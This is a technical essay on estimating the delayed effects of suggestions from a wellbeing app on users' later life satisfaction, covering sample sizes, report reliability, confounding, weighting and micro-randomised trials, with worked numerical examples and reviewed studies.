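At each decision time, the algorithm compares the estimated immediate benefit of a suggestion with $\eta(X)$, the estimated reduction in future steps from sending it at the current dosage. Every night it recalculates $\eta$ from a deliberately simple model of how dosage changes and affects rewards. It sends the suggestion with a probability equal to the chance, given its current estimates, that the benefit exceeds the future loss. For instance, if the estimated benefit is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the app sends the suggestion 84% of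 the time when the future loss is 0.05, but only 16% of the time when it is 0.15. The designers also keep the probability away from 0 and 1 so that researchers can analyse the data afterwards.

This solves a narrower problem than that of the day-10 suggestion. The dosage captures one kind of delayed effect, the harm from too many messages, over a period of days. After 80 days, a single suggestion's contribution to the dosage has shrunk to about a billionth of its initial size. The algorithm cannot credit a suggestion that starts a habit and brings benefits months later.

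Anna Trella, Susan Murphy and colleagues designed the algorithm for Oralytics, a toothbrushing app, with a reward that accounts for the burden of messages. The app decides twice a day whether to send a message. The reward is a score for the quality of the next brushing session, minus a penalty if the app sends a message to someone who has already received many in the past week. The penalty applies after fewer messages for people who already brush well, since they have less to gain from another reminder. The team has since used the algorithm in a clinical trial.

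A penalty like this makes learning much easier, because the program can treat each decision almost separately. But the program doesn't learn how today's message affects next month's brushing, so the designers have to estimate that in advance. If they set the penalty too low, the program will tend to send too many messages.

HeartSteps is designed to get people to walk more, and Oralytics to get them to brush their teeth better. Neither targets wellbeing itself. Both goals are probably good for people, but success at either would not show that an algorithm can find out what improves someone's life. Steps and brushing are also unusually convenient targets, because a device can measure them within minutes without asking anyone a question.

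### Predicted satisfaction as a reward

Some recommender systems come closer by using people's own answers. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender* (2022), Konstantina Christakopoulou and colleagues used surveys that asked users to rate items they had just consumed. Users rate only a tiny fraction of what they see, so the researchers trained one network to predict the missing ratings and used its predictions in the reward for a second network, which chooses the recommendations. They reported promising results from live experiments on a large commercial platform. Predicted satisfaction becomes part of the goal, so this isn't potential-based shaping, despite the paper's title.

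The approach handles sparse answers well because one survey response can inform the predicted ratings of many similar items. It helps less with delay, because a rating given soon after a video ends indicates whether the user liked that video, and someone could rate every video highly and still regret the evening spent watching. The predictions are also based on people who chose to answer, who may differ from those who didn't. To adapt the method to long-term wellbeing, a developer would have to predict the day-90 report instead, which would require the same assumptions as the surrogate index.

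### Surrogates compared with long experiments

Sigerson and colleagues asked 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities how often early results point in the wrong direction, and most considered such reversals rare. For example, in a set of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the same measure they cared about later.

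The exceptions are more worrying for a wellbeing app. Participants said that reversals were more common when a change affected the quality of content, and the public record includes several cases:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Less time spent | More time spent after a year |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a group of users | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
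| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the comparison group after three months |

In each case, the version that most people would probably call worse for users had the better early numbers. An app that tries to improve people's lives makes changes of this kind all the time. The evidence that early and late results generally agree also comes from comparing one business measure with itself at two times, whereas mood and life satisfaction are different measures. Sigerson and colleagues add that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

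Their participants trusted surrogates learned from experiments more than those learned from ordinary records. In a 21-month experiment with advertising on Pandora, an internet radio service, several standard methods for observational data gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, sometimes with the wrong sign. Two organisations reported that their observational indices usually led to the right decisions, but such checks often have too little data to detect a failure.

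Learning a surrogate from experiments takes at least as many long experiments as the surrogate has components, and few organisations have enough. Noise can also create a false relationship between effects on mood and effects on the final report. If one group in an experiment happens to contain more contented people, both its mood ratings and its final reports will be high. Across 20 experiments with suggestions that have no effect, the mood effects would then appear to predict the report effects. Splitting each experiment's users at random and estimating the mood effect from one half and the report effect from the other removes this error.

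Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment. For the app, this means following some users to day 90 even when an index provides an estimate on day 20. With 1,000 users, this day-90 check could not reliably distinguish the index's estimate of 0.2 from no effect. To find out whether the index works, a developer would need to pool checks across many suggestions or recruit many more users.

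## How many people and reports each method needs

Better credit assignment might make up for rare and noisy wellbeing reports, or the app might need more people and better measurements. That depends on how much the reports vary for reasons unrelated to wellbeing and how much interventions change them, both of which researchers have measured.

### How reliable wellbeing reports are

In *The Reliability of Subjective Well-Being Measures*, Krueger and Schkade (2007) asked 229 working women in Texas the same questions on two Thursdays, two weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.59 for a life-satisfaction question and 0.64 for net affect (good feelings minus bad ones over the previous day, weighted by how long each lasted), compared with 0.96 for household income.

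If a report $y$ is the sum of true satisfaction $y^*$ and an unrelated error $e$, this correlation estimates the reliability ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{var}(y^*)}{\text{var}(y^*) + \text{var}(e)}.$$

On this reading, 41% of the variance in life-satisfaction answers is noise. The true share is smaller if the women's satisfaction really changed within the two weeks, and larger if their errors were similar both times.

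Longer questionnaires usually give more consistent scores. Krueger and Schkade list earlier studies of a five-question life-satisfaction scale in which people's first and second scores had a correlation of 0.83 after two weeks and 0.84 after a month, although one study found only 0.50 after ten weeks. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025) found that loneliness scores changed little over four weeks, with each extra point at the start associated with 0.88 extra points at the end.

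### How large the effects are

The largest relevant trials are the two in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid 27% of participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. Meta invited 10.6 million Facebook users to get a main sample of 19,857. The Instagram sample had 15,585 people.

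The longer break from Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and the longer break from Instagram by 0.041. The Facebook result remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the study's 61 main outcomes, most of them political. The correction raised the Instagram result's p-value from 0.016 to 0.14. An earlier Facebook trial led by two of the same researchers randomised 2,897 people, but a simple comparison of two equal groups would need about 8,700 to reliably detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations.

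Trials of chatbots have been smaller. Fang and colleagues, a team from MIT and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to one of three kinds of conversation. After adjustment for time spent, voice users ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a four-point scale, or about 0.05 standard deviations. With about 327 people each for text and the two voices, comparing one final score per person would reliably detect only differences of about 0.08 points or more, even after adjustment for initial loneliness, so the result needs replication. Everyone was assigned to use ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using it made people more or less lonely.

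*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) randomised 2,302 people in the UK to nine versions of a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight versions gave advice about health, careers or relationships, and the ninth was a chat about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. The advice groups' wellbeing differed from the hobby group's by −0.02 on a combined score, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Anderson and colleagues cite this trial as evidence that people take AI advice without their wellbeing improving. That reading is fair but limited, because the trial had no group without a conversation, so both kinds of conversation might have helped or harmed wellbeing.

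The interval is unusually narrow for a trial with about 250 people in the control group. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one score and subtracted each person's starting score. If the combined score has a standard deviation near 1, the trial would have needed five or six times as many people to get the same precision from a single final score with the same spread.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result, from a six-week trial of a wellbeing app with 486 US students. By week 6, students with the app rated their positive feelings 0.33 standard deviations higher than students on a waiting list did. Depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The students knew whether they had the app, which could have affected their answers, and three of the researchers have ties to the company behind it. Six main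 measures improved significantly relative to the control group, but their p-values for change over time were all between 0.02 and 0.05, so none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for six tests.

All these treatments except the single conversation lasted longer than one suggestion, and the conversation had no detectable lasting effect relative to the hobby chat. The app example assumes that one suggestion still has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations 80 days later. That is larger than the effect of five extra weeks without Facebook, so the example probably understates how many people and reports each method needs.

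### Finding day 10

To compare two equal groups, a trial needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

people in each. Here $d$ is the effect in standard deviations, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a real effect. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, so an effect of 0.1 needs about 1,570 people per group.

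This assumes the developer already suspects day 10. If the developer tests all 90 days, about four or five useless suggestions would pass the usual test by chance. A Bonferroni correction divides $\alpha$ by 90, which raises the first $z$ value to 3.45 and the requirement to about 3,700 people per group. Because the app flips a separate coin each day, the same 7,400 people can work for all 90 comparisons.

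| Effect in standard deviations | Example | People per group, one known day | People per group, 90 days tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | Average psychological intervention | 215 | 510 |
| 0.10 | The day-10 suggestion | 1,570 | 3,700 |
| 0.06 | Longer break from Facebook | 4,360 | 10,200 |
| 0.05 | Half the day-10 effect | 6,280 | 14,700 |
| 0.041 | Longer break from Instagram | 9,340 | 21,900 |

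The first example is the average effect that Allcott and colleagues take from a review of 419 trials. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by $d^2$, so it is risky to plan for an optimistic effect. For example, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied personalised AI advice over five days. It aimed for 380 people in each of three groups, enough to detect an effect of 0.30 with at least 90% power, and ended up with 992 in total. Detecting an effect of 0.1 with the same design would take about 3,400 people per group.

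Unreliable answers increase these numbers. If a suggestion moves true satisfaction by 0.1 of its standard deviation, a question with reliability 0.59 reduces the observed effect to 0.077. Each group then needs 1,570/0.59, or about 2,660 people, for a known day, and 6,250 for 90 days.

In the app example, the standard deviation of 2 points already includes this noise, so better questions would reduce the number of people needed. Suppose the reliability of the day-90 question is 0.59. Asking it twice, a few days apart, and averaging the answers would lower the number for a known day from 1,570 to about 1,250 per group. A questionnaire with reliability 0.83 would lower it to about 1,120, and a perfect measure to about 930. Even a perfect measure would require a large sample because real differences between people's lives would remain.

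People also drop out. About 10% of Allcott and colleagues' Facebook sample didn't complete the final survey, although they were paid to do so. At that rate, an app that needs 7,400 final reports would have to recruit about 8,200 people, and more if the dropouts differ from the rest.

### How much information the reports contain

The formula describes one statistical test. One way to check whether a better algorithm could avoid it is to look at how much information actions carry about returns. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) argue that credit assignment is hard when actions carry little of this information, not because rewards are rare. In their example, a developer adds the same constant reward to every step of a task that had almost no rewards. This makes feedback plentiful but leaves the task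 exactly as hard as before. A bonus for getting closer to the goal would help, because it depends on what the program did.

Their measure of this information is the density of a task, described earlier:

$$I(A; Z \mid S) = E\big[D_{KL}\big(p(Z \mid s, a)\,\|\,p(Z \mid s)\big)\big],$$

where $Z$ is the return and $D_{KL}$ is the difference between the two distributions. A task is $\varepsilon$-information-sparse if this quantity is at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy the program might start with. Arumugam and colleagues also prove that the information between one step and the return is the average logarithm of the hindsight ratio, which was 1.055 for a high report in the app. This agrees with the earlier finding that learning the hindsight distribution adds no information.

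At 0.0018 bits per user for the day-10 suggestion, a thousand reports can provide at most 1.8 bits about which day matters. Identifying one of 90 equally likely days takes 6.5 bits, so any algorithm that has only the suggestions and the final reports needs at least about 3,600 users to identify the day with near certainty.

In this example, simply comparing mean reports works about as well as any method. If exactly one day matters, and we know the size of its effect but not which day it is, Bayes' rule ranks the days in almost exactly the same order as that comparison. Choosing the day with the largest gain finds day 10 about 21% of the time with 1,000 users, and 80% of the time with about 4,600. One-step TD learning without replay does worse because it wastes data, but no algorithm can do noticeably better without more information.

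Other measurements can provide the extra information. In the variation where the suggestion works by getting people to see friends every week, the habit carries about 0.0073 bits of information about the suggestion, four times as much as the final report, so TD learning needed only about a quarter as many users when the app recorded the habit.

### What each approach can save

The table shows the total number of users needed for 80% power in the app, depending on what else it records. Each row adds one kind of information to the suggestions and final reports.

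| Extra information | Approaches that can use it | Users, one known day | Users, 90 days tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All that learn from the final report | 3,100 | 7,400 |
| A starting score that explains a quarter of the variance | Any method with a baseline, including shaping | 2,400 | 5,500 |
| Unrelated events that explain 59% of the variance | Return decomposition, synthetic returns, hindsight with an informed baseline | 1,300 | 3,000 |
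| The habit through which the suggestion works | TD learning, state-conditional hindsight, the surrogate index | 800 | 1,900 |

These figures are best cases because they leave out the data needed to learn how illnesses and holidays affect reports. An earlier example assumed that such events explained three quarters of the variance, which is probably too high for a single life-satisfaction question. If 41% of the variance is noise, events can explain at most the other 59%, unless the app also records what caused the user's passing mood on the day of the survey.

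The last row also depends on the assumptions behind TD learning and the surrogate index, above all that the suggestion works only through the habit.

Pooling can reduce the number of users needed much further, but only with the right assumption about what to pool. Comparing mean reports already pools people. A developer could also pool the suggestions by assuming that all 90 have the same effect, so that only the number of suggestions matters. If each suggestion added 0.02 points, detecting the common effect would take about 3,500 users, a ninetieth of the roughly 314,000 needed to test one known day. But if only day 10 worked, pooling would average its 0.2 points with 89 zeros, and the app would need about 280,000 users, 90 times the 3,100 needed to test day 10 alone.

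Prior knowledge about which days matter would reduce the number of users needed, but the number would still be in the thousands. If a language model, or experience with earlier suggestions, correctly narrowed the candidates from 90 days to five, the requirement would fall from 7,400 users to about 4,700. Confirming a correct guess of day 10 would still take about 3,100 users.

### Games, language models and one person's life

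In game experiments, RUDDER learned The Choice, with a delay of 35 steps, in about 3,850 episodes, fewer than the 7,400 records the app would need. But a computer can play thousands of short episodes quickly, while following 7,400 users for 90 days each adds up to about 1,800 years of their lives. Synthetic returns took up to 1.5 billion steps to learn Atari Skiing, over 2,000 times as many as the 7,400 users' daily decisions. Game experiments can therefore show that a method handles delay without showing that it needs little enough data to use with people.

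With a language model, a developer can often return to the same point in a task, try two actions and let the model continue from each. Zhang shows that the average difference in outcome is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect, provided that both branches start from the same complete state and continue under the same conditions. Putting the same text back into the model doesn't necessarily restore every hidden part of that state. For an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, the developer would need about 1,570 continuations of each action. More computation can mostly meet that need, though it could be expensive for a long task.

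A decision can't be rerun for the same person at the same moment, so the closest substitute is to repeat it later with that person. This works when effects appear quickly and fade before the next decision. A micro-randomised trial uses this approach, randomising each participant's treatment again at every decision point. NeCamp, Sen and colleagues (2020) used this design in the Intern Health Study, whose outcomes included mood (*Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*). If a suggestion changed the next day's mood by 0.1 standard deviations and the noise were independent from day to day, detecting its average effect would take roughly 3,100 observations. A trial could collect that many from 35 people with one decision a day for 90 days.

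This design saves little when the outcome is a single report 80 days later, because each person still gives only one report. One person who repeated the 90-day programme would need about 770 years to measure the day-10 effect on herself, even if nothing else about her changed.

### An experiment to compare the methods

The methods could be compared directly in a trial about the size of the Facebook experiment. Researchers would recruit enough people to get final reports from 20,000, have the app flip a separate coin for each of 90 suggestions, and record moods, habits, illnesses and other events along the way. The standard error for each day's effect would be about 0.03 points, so the trial would clearly detect an effect of 0.2 points and probably one of 0.1.

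The researchers would then divide the participants at random into 20 groups of 1,000. They would use each method on one group at a time to identify the most useful suggestion, then check the answer against the randomised comparison in the other 19 groups. They would run every method twice, once with only the suggestions and final reports and once with the full record. They would have to fix each method's settings in advance, because trying many settings could make a method win by chance.

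If the results resembled the app example, comparing mean reports would identify the right day in about four of the 20 groups. With the full record, a method that used the habit as well as possible would be right in about 15. If a method were right that often using only suggestions and final reports, with no outside knowledge of which suggestions work, the calculations in this section would be wrong about real wellbeing data, and better algorithms could make up for rare and noisy outcomes. If the methods improved only with the full record, developers would gain more from better measurement than from new ways of dividing up the same report.

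## Whether the data can show what caused a change in wellbeing

With enough reports, any of the methods described so far can identify which suggestions are correlated with high wellbeing, but collecting more reports does not show whether those suggestions raised anyone's wellbeing. Reinforcement learning researchers usually train a program on actions that it chose itself with known probabilities, so its records come from a kind of experiment. Statisticians often have to work with records of decisions made by doctors, companies or patients who did not write down their reasons. The dispute is over which kind of record an ordinary usage log resembles.

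### A message for people in a hard spell

So far the app has flipped a fair coin each day, so users who received the day-10 suggestion resembled those who did not. Suppose instead that a counsellor decides who gets a supportive message on day 10. Half the users are in a hard spell, such as a divorce or an illness, which the counsellor hears about by phone but the app does not record. The counsellor sends the message to 80% of these users and 20% of the others. Without the message, users in a hard spell would report an average wellbeing of 5, and the others 7. The message raises every user's score by 0.2.

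Of the people who receive the message, 80% are in a hard spell, so their mean report is 0.8 × 5.2 + 0.2 × 7.2 = 5.6. Only 20% of the others are in a hard spell, so their mean is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.6. The message therefore seems to lower reports by one point, even though it raises them by 0.2 both for people in a hard spell and for people who aren't.

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain this kind of error as a confusion between conditioning and intervening. Conditioning looks at the people who happened to receive the message, while intervening sends it to everybody:

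$$E[Y \mid A = 1] = 5.6, \qquad E[Y \mid do(A = 1)] = 6.2,$$

where $Y$ is the report and $A = 1$ means that the user received the message. If nobody received it, the mean would be 6.0.

The table shows what four of the approaches would learn from unlimited data. Its figures use an assumed standard deviation of 1.73 points among reports from users in the same circumstances, which keeps the overall standard deviation under a fair coin at 2 points.

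| Approach | Credit for sending | Fair coin | Counsellor, spell unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD learning with traces | Change in the predicted report | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Return decomposition | Payment for day 10 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Hindsight credit assignment | Ratio for a report of 7 or more | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Synthetic returns | Regression coefficient | +0.2 | −1.0 |

TD learning propagates the predictions of 5.6 and 6.6 back to day 10, and $\lambda$ only affects how it does so. An LSTM would learn the same two predictions and assign the difference between them to day 10. A hindsight classifier would learn, correctly, that people with high reports had rarely received the message. A policy trained on any of these numbers would stop sending the message.

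A better predictor does not help because the predictions are already right. People known only to have received the message will report 5.6 on average. But the same records could also come from an app whose users have no hard spells, where a fair coin decides who gets the message and the message does lower the mean report by a point. We therefore can't tell from the log which of the two apps produced it, or whether the message lowered the reports.

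Zhang proves the general point with an extreme case where a hidden coin flip determines who receives the action and every recorded outcome is a success. In one possible world, the people who received the action would have failed without it. In another, the people who did not receive it would have failed with it. The average effect is +1/2 in the first world and −1/2 in the second, but both produce identical records.

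### Weighting by the probability of sending

If the app records the hard spell and includes it in the state, all four approaches can recover the difference of 0.2. Inverse-probability weighting does so without a model of how the spell affects reports. It divides each report by the probability of the action that the user actually received. If $p$ is a user's probability of receiving the message,

$$E[Y \mid do(A=1)] = E\Big[\frac{A\,Y}{p}\Big], \qquad E[Y \mid do(A=0)] = E\Big[\frac{(1-A)\,Y}{1-p}\Big].$$

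| Group | Share of users | Mean report | Probability of what happened | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard spell, message | 40% | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Hard spell, no message | 10% | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5 |
| No hard spell, message | 10% | 7.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| No hard spell, no message | 40% | 7.0 | 0.8 | 1.25 |

After weighting, each group counts for half of a full population. The mean is (5.2 + 7.2)/2 = 6.2 with the message and (5.0 + 7.0)/2 = 6.0 without it, so the effect is +0.2.

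The raw formula is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.51 for 1,000 users, because it multiplies some reports by 5. Subtracting a good prediction from each report before weighting lowers the standard error to 0.14. So a better predictor helps, but only if the developer knows the probabilities.

The developer doesn't need to know why the probabilities differ. If the app logged 0.8 or 0.2 for each user, weighting by that number would give the right answer even if the log didn't record hard spells. A system that randomises its own actions and logs the probabilities avoids the problem because a hidden circumstance can affect the user's report but can affect the random choice of action only through the logged probability.

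However, not every automated system qualifies. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that even technology companies' automated policies depend on information that nobody logs. The probability of sending a message must also stay away from 0 and 1. If everyone in a difficult period received the message, reweighting the data could not show how they would have fared without it.

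### What randomised sending leaves open

Randomisation identifies the effect of sending a message, but users decide whether to read it and act on it. Suppose 40% of users open the message and it helps only them. An average effect of 0.2 across everyone who was sent the message then means an average gain of 0.5 for those who open it. Comparing people who opened the message with people who ignored it would not isolate the message's effect, since people in a hard spell may ignore more messages. Users also decide whether to answer the survey. If the message annoys some unhappy users into leaving, the survey will overstate the average wellbeing of everyone who was sent it.

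Outside events are less of a threat because a recession or a heatwave affects recipients and non-recipients alike, adding noise without favouring either group. Such events can still change a message's effect, so one that helps during a lockdown may do nothing a year later.

The hardest case is an earlier action that changes later circumstances. Suppose the app flips a coin to decide who gets the day-10 message, and the message lowers the share of users in a hard spell on day 40 from 50% to 40%. The message helps only through this reduction. On day 40, the app sends a second message with probability 0.8 to users in a hard spell and 0.2 to the others. The second message raises a recipient's wellbeing by 0.2.

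To estimate the effect of the second message, the developer must adjust for the day-40 spell. However, a regression that includes the spell shows no effect for the first message, because that message's whole effect comes through the spell. A regression that omits the spell makes the second message look harmful. Weighting avoids this conflict by treating each decision separately, using the probability that applied at the time. It gives 0.188 as the full effect of the first message, which is a gain of 0.2 from fewer hard spells minus 0.012 because fewer users receive a second message (44% instead of 50%).

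### Micro-randomised trials and late outcomes

A micro-randomised trial builds these probabilities into its design. It has a fixed schedule of decision points, often hundreds per person. At each one, the app checks whether the participant is eligible, since a message to someone who is driving would be dangerous. If the participant is eligible, the app randomises the treatment with a known probability and then measures a proximal outcome, such as the number of steps in the next half hour. In MARS, a ten-day trial with people trying to quit smoking, the app could randomise participants up to six times a day to no prompt, an easy exercise or a more demanding one.

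The usual analysis estimates a causal excursion effect, which *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines for yes-or-no outcomes. The effect compares two departures from the trial's policy at one decision point, treating and not treating. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that the effect's sign shows whether treating more or less often than the trial did would improve the proximal outcome. Most analyses consider only the proximal outcome. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) also uses immediate outcomes and calls this the most common practice.

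Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, extends the idea to an outcome measured once, at the end of the study. Let $D$ be the trial's policy, and let $D_{t \to 1}$ and $D_{t \to 0}$ be the same policy except that at decision point $t$ the app always treats an eligible participant, or never treats. The average effect is

$$\tau(t) = E\big[Y(D_{t \to 1}) - Y(D_{t \to 0})\big].$$

This is what someone who runs the wellbeing app wants to know about day 10. The estimate rests on three assumptions:

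- One participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and the recorded outcome is the one that belongs to the treatments actually received.
- Every eligible participant could have received either option.
- Given the recorded history, the choice of treatment does not depend on how the participant would respond.

The trial's design guarantees the last two. The first could fail if the app suggests phoning a friend and the call cheers up that friend, who is also a user.

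If participants are always eligible, the estimate is the weighted difference from the hard-spell example, applied to one decision at a time. Each weight uses only one probability, so the weights do not become extremely large over hundreds of decisions. Qian also subtracts predictions to reduce noise and proves that the estimate remains consistent even if the prediction model is wrong.

The effect of a suggestion depends on what else the app sends. Suppose each suggestion adds 0.2 points, but each pair on consecutive days takes away 0.2 because it is a burden. If the app sends suggestions on half of all days, adding one more has an average effect of about zero, because on average one of the two neighbouring days already has a suggestion. If it sends them on a tenth of days, the average effect is 0.16. An estimate from one app may therefore be wrong for an app that sends suggestions more or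 less often.

Qian applied the method to the first HeartSteps trial, in which 37 adults had 210 decision points each over six weeks. Participants were eligible about 80% of the time, and the app then sent an activity suggestion with probability 0.6. The late outcome was the average daily step count in week 6:

| Effect on daily steps in week 6 | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average suggestion in weeks 1 to 5 | +69 | −107 to 245 |
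| Suggestion at the first decision point | +344 | −74 to 761 |
| Change in the effect per later decision point | −3.4 | −7.5 to 0.7 |

Qian concludes that early suggestions may have a stronger long-term effect than later ones, but every interval includes zero. A stronger early effect would matter for credit assignment because eligibility traces favour recent actions. The average estimate is hard to believe, because if the effects of separate suggestions simply added up, those in the first five weeks would have produced about 7,000 extra steps a day. The trial shows that researchers can estimate delayed effects without confounding, but 37 people are far too few to estimate them well.

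*Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data* (2025) divides a delayed effect into a part that passes through an intermediate measurement and a part that does not. This would help test whether a suggestion works by changing mood. But as with the surrogate index, randomising the suggestion does not rule out confounding between mood and the final report.

### Comparing whole policies

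A developer may also want to know how users would fare under a different policy for all 90 days. Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026), in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*, estimate this for a family of policies. Each policy $q^\theta$ sends with a probability that depends on the person's current state, such as how bad she feels, and $\theta$ determines how strongly. The regimen-response curve gives the mean final outcome for each $\theta$:

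$$\psi(\theta) = E\Big[Y \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{q^\theta(A_t \mid S_t)}{\pi_t(A_t \mid H_t)}\Big],$$

where $\pi_t$ is the trial's own probability, $S_t$ the current state and $H_t$ the full history. The best policy is at the top of the curve (the researchers also subtract a penalty that discourages extreme policies). The causal assumptions are essentially the same as for a single decision, but the weights are now products of $T$ ratios.

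These products become unstable even when the policy changes only slightly. If the wellbeing app's new policy sent suggestions with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, each day's ratio would be 1.2 if the app sent a suggestion and 0.8 if it didn't. After 90 days the weights would vary so much that 1,000 users would provide about as much information as 29 who had followed the new policy.

Wolf and colleagues reduce the instability by "tilting" the new policy towards the trial's policy, most strongly at early decision points. At step $t$, the tilted policy moves a fraction $(t/T)^\alpha$ of the way from the trial's policy to the new one, and the data determine $\alpha$. In simulations with 1,000 participants, 50 decision points and known probabilities, tilting reduced the typical error in the estimate of the best $\theta$ from 0.24 to 0.07, on a scale from −0.73 to 0.73. With 100 participants, the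 error fell only from 0.63 to 0.48, so the method gave little information about which policy was best.

Tilting works poorly for the day-10 problem. With $\alpha = 1$, the tilted policy makes only 11% of the intended change on day 10, so the estimate leaves out most of the benefit. Wolf and colleagues suggest protecting early decisions instead when researchers expect those to matter most, but a developer would have to know beforehand that they do. Wolf and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data.

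### Bounds when the spell stays hidden

If nobody recorded the spell or the probabilities, a developer can still ask how wrong the log could be. Sensitivity analysis assumes a limit on the influence of hidden factors and finds every effect that is consistent with both the limit and the data. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, states the limit in terms of odds:

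$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \le \frac{\text{odds of sending, given the hidden factor}}{\text{odds of sending, given only the record}} \le \Gamma.$$

$\Gamma = 1$ means there is no hidden confounding. In the hard-spell example, the odds for users in a spell are 4 but the recorded odds are 1, so $\Gamma = 4$. The correct weight for any user then lies between 0.625 and 2.5, relative to an average of 1. Giving the highest weights to the best reports produces one bound, and giving them to the worst reports produces the other.

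If hard spells and the message were the only reasons reports differed, the effect would lie between −1.3 and +0.2 points. With the app's usual spread of reports, the range is about −3.0 to +1.0, and collecting more reports would not narrow this range. The bounds are more useful for testing how fragile a finding is. They already include zero at $\Gamma$ of about 2, so a hidden factor that moved the probability of a message between one third and two thirds could explain the whole apparent harm.

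Confounding is much worse when it affects every decision. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which the actions do nothing, but one hidden factor influences all the actions and the outcome. Suppose the counsellor sends a useless suggestion each day with probability 0.52 to users in a hard spell and 0.48 to the others, and the spells last all 90 days. Comparing users who did and didn't receive the suggestion on a single day would give a bias of only 0.08 points. But among people who received all 90 suggestions, those in a hard spell would outnumber the others by about 1,300 to 1. A method that evaluates whole policies would predict a mean report of about 5 for always sending and 7 for never sending, although the true mean is 6 for both.

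The bounds are more informative if hidden factors affect only one known decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, whose unrecorded illnesses influenced only the first decision about antibiotics. With their method, the bounds for treating and not treating did not overlap until confounding reached $\Gamma = 5.6$, compared with 1.75 for a simpler bound. Their $\Gamma$ compares two patients with each other instead of with the average, and the hard-spell example has a value of 16 on that scale. They found that estimation became difficult beyond ten steps because too few patients followed the policy of interest.

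How long the hidden factor lasts also matters. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) computes the tightest bounds that confounded data can support over an unlimited horizon. Bruns-Smith attributes that paper's relatively narrow bounds to its assumption that hidden factors are drawn afresh at each step, which might fit a bad night's sleep but not a divorce. Bruns-Smith also shows that the existing bounds for lasting factors are "extremely conservative".

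### Using two rough signs of the hidden spell

Proximal methods use two imperfect measurements of the hidden factor to try to estimate the effect itself. ("Proximal" refers to these proxy measurements, not to proximal outcomes.) Suppose the app recorded poor sleep on day 9 and a missed appointment the week before. Each occurs in 70% of users in a hard spell and 30% of other users, and the two are unrelated within each group.

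Adjusting for poor sleep in the ordinary way only moves the apparent effect from −1.0 to −0.87, because many people in a hard spell sleep well. We can use the missed appointments to estimate how much the sleep record leaves out. Among users who received the message, those who missed an appointment slept worse and reported lower satisfaction, in both cases because more of them were in a hard spell. Dividing the difference in satisfaction by the difference in sleep shows that the mean report is 0.05 points lower for each extra percentage point of poor sleepers. Poor sleepers make up 62% of recipients and 38% of non-recipients, so hard spells should lower the recipients' mean by 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 points. It is actually 1.0 points lower, which leaves an effect of +0.2 for the message.

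This answer is exact only if strict conditions hold. Missing an appointment must not affect the report or sleep except through its link to the hard spell. Poor sleep must not directly influence the counsellor's decision, and both signs must depend on the spell strongly enough to be informative. The developer has to argue for these conditions from knowledge of people's lives, because they cannot be fully tested from the log. The estimate is also much noisier than one from a log that records the spell. Its standard error with 1,000 users is about 0.45, and matching the other estimate's precision would take roughly 11 times as many users.

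### An experiment on the log itself

Researchers could settle the dispute for a particular app by randomly assigning its users to two groups. In the first group, the app would choose at random who gets each suggestion. In the second, the counsellor or the existing software would choose as usual, and the app would keep its ordinary log. The researchers would then apply each credit method to that log and compare its estimates with the effects measured in the first group.

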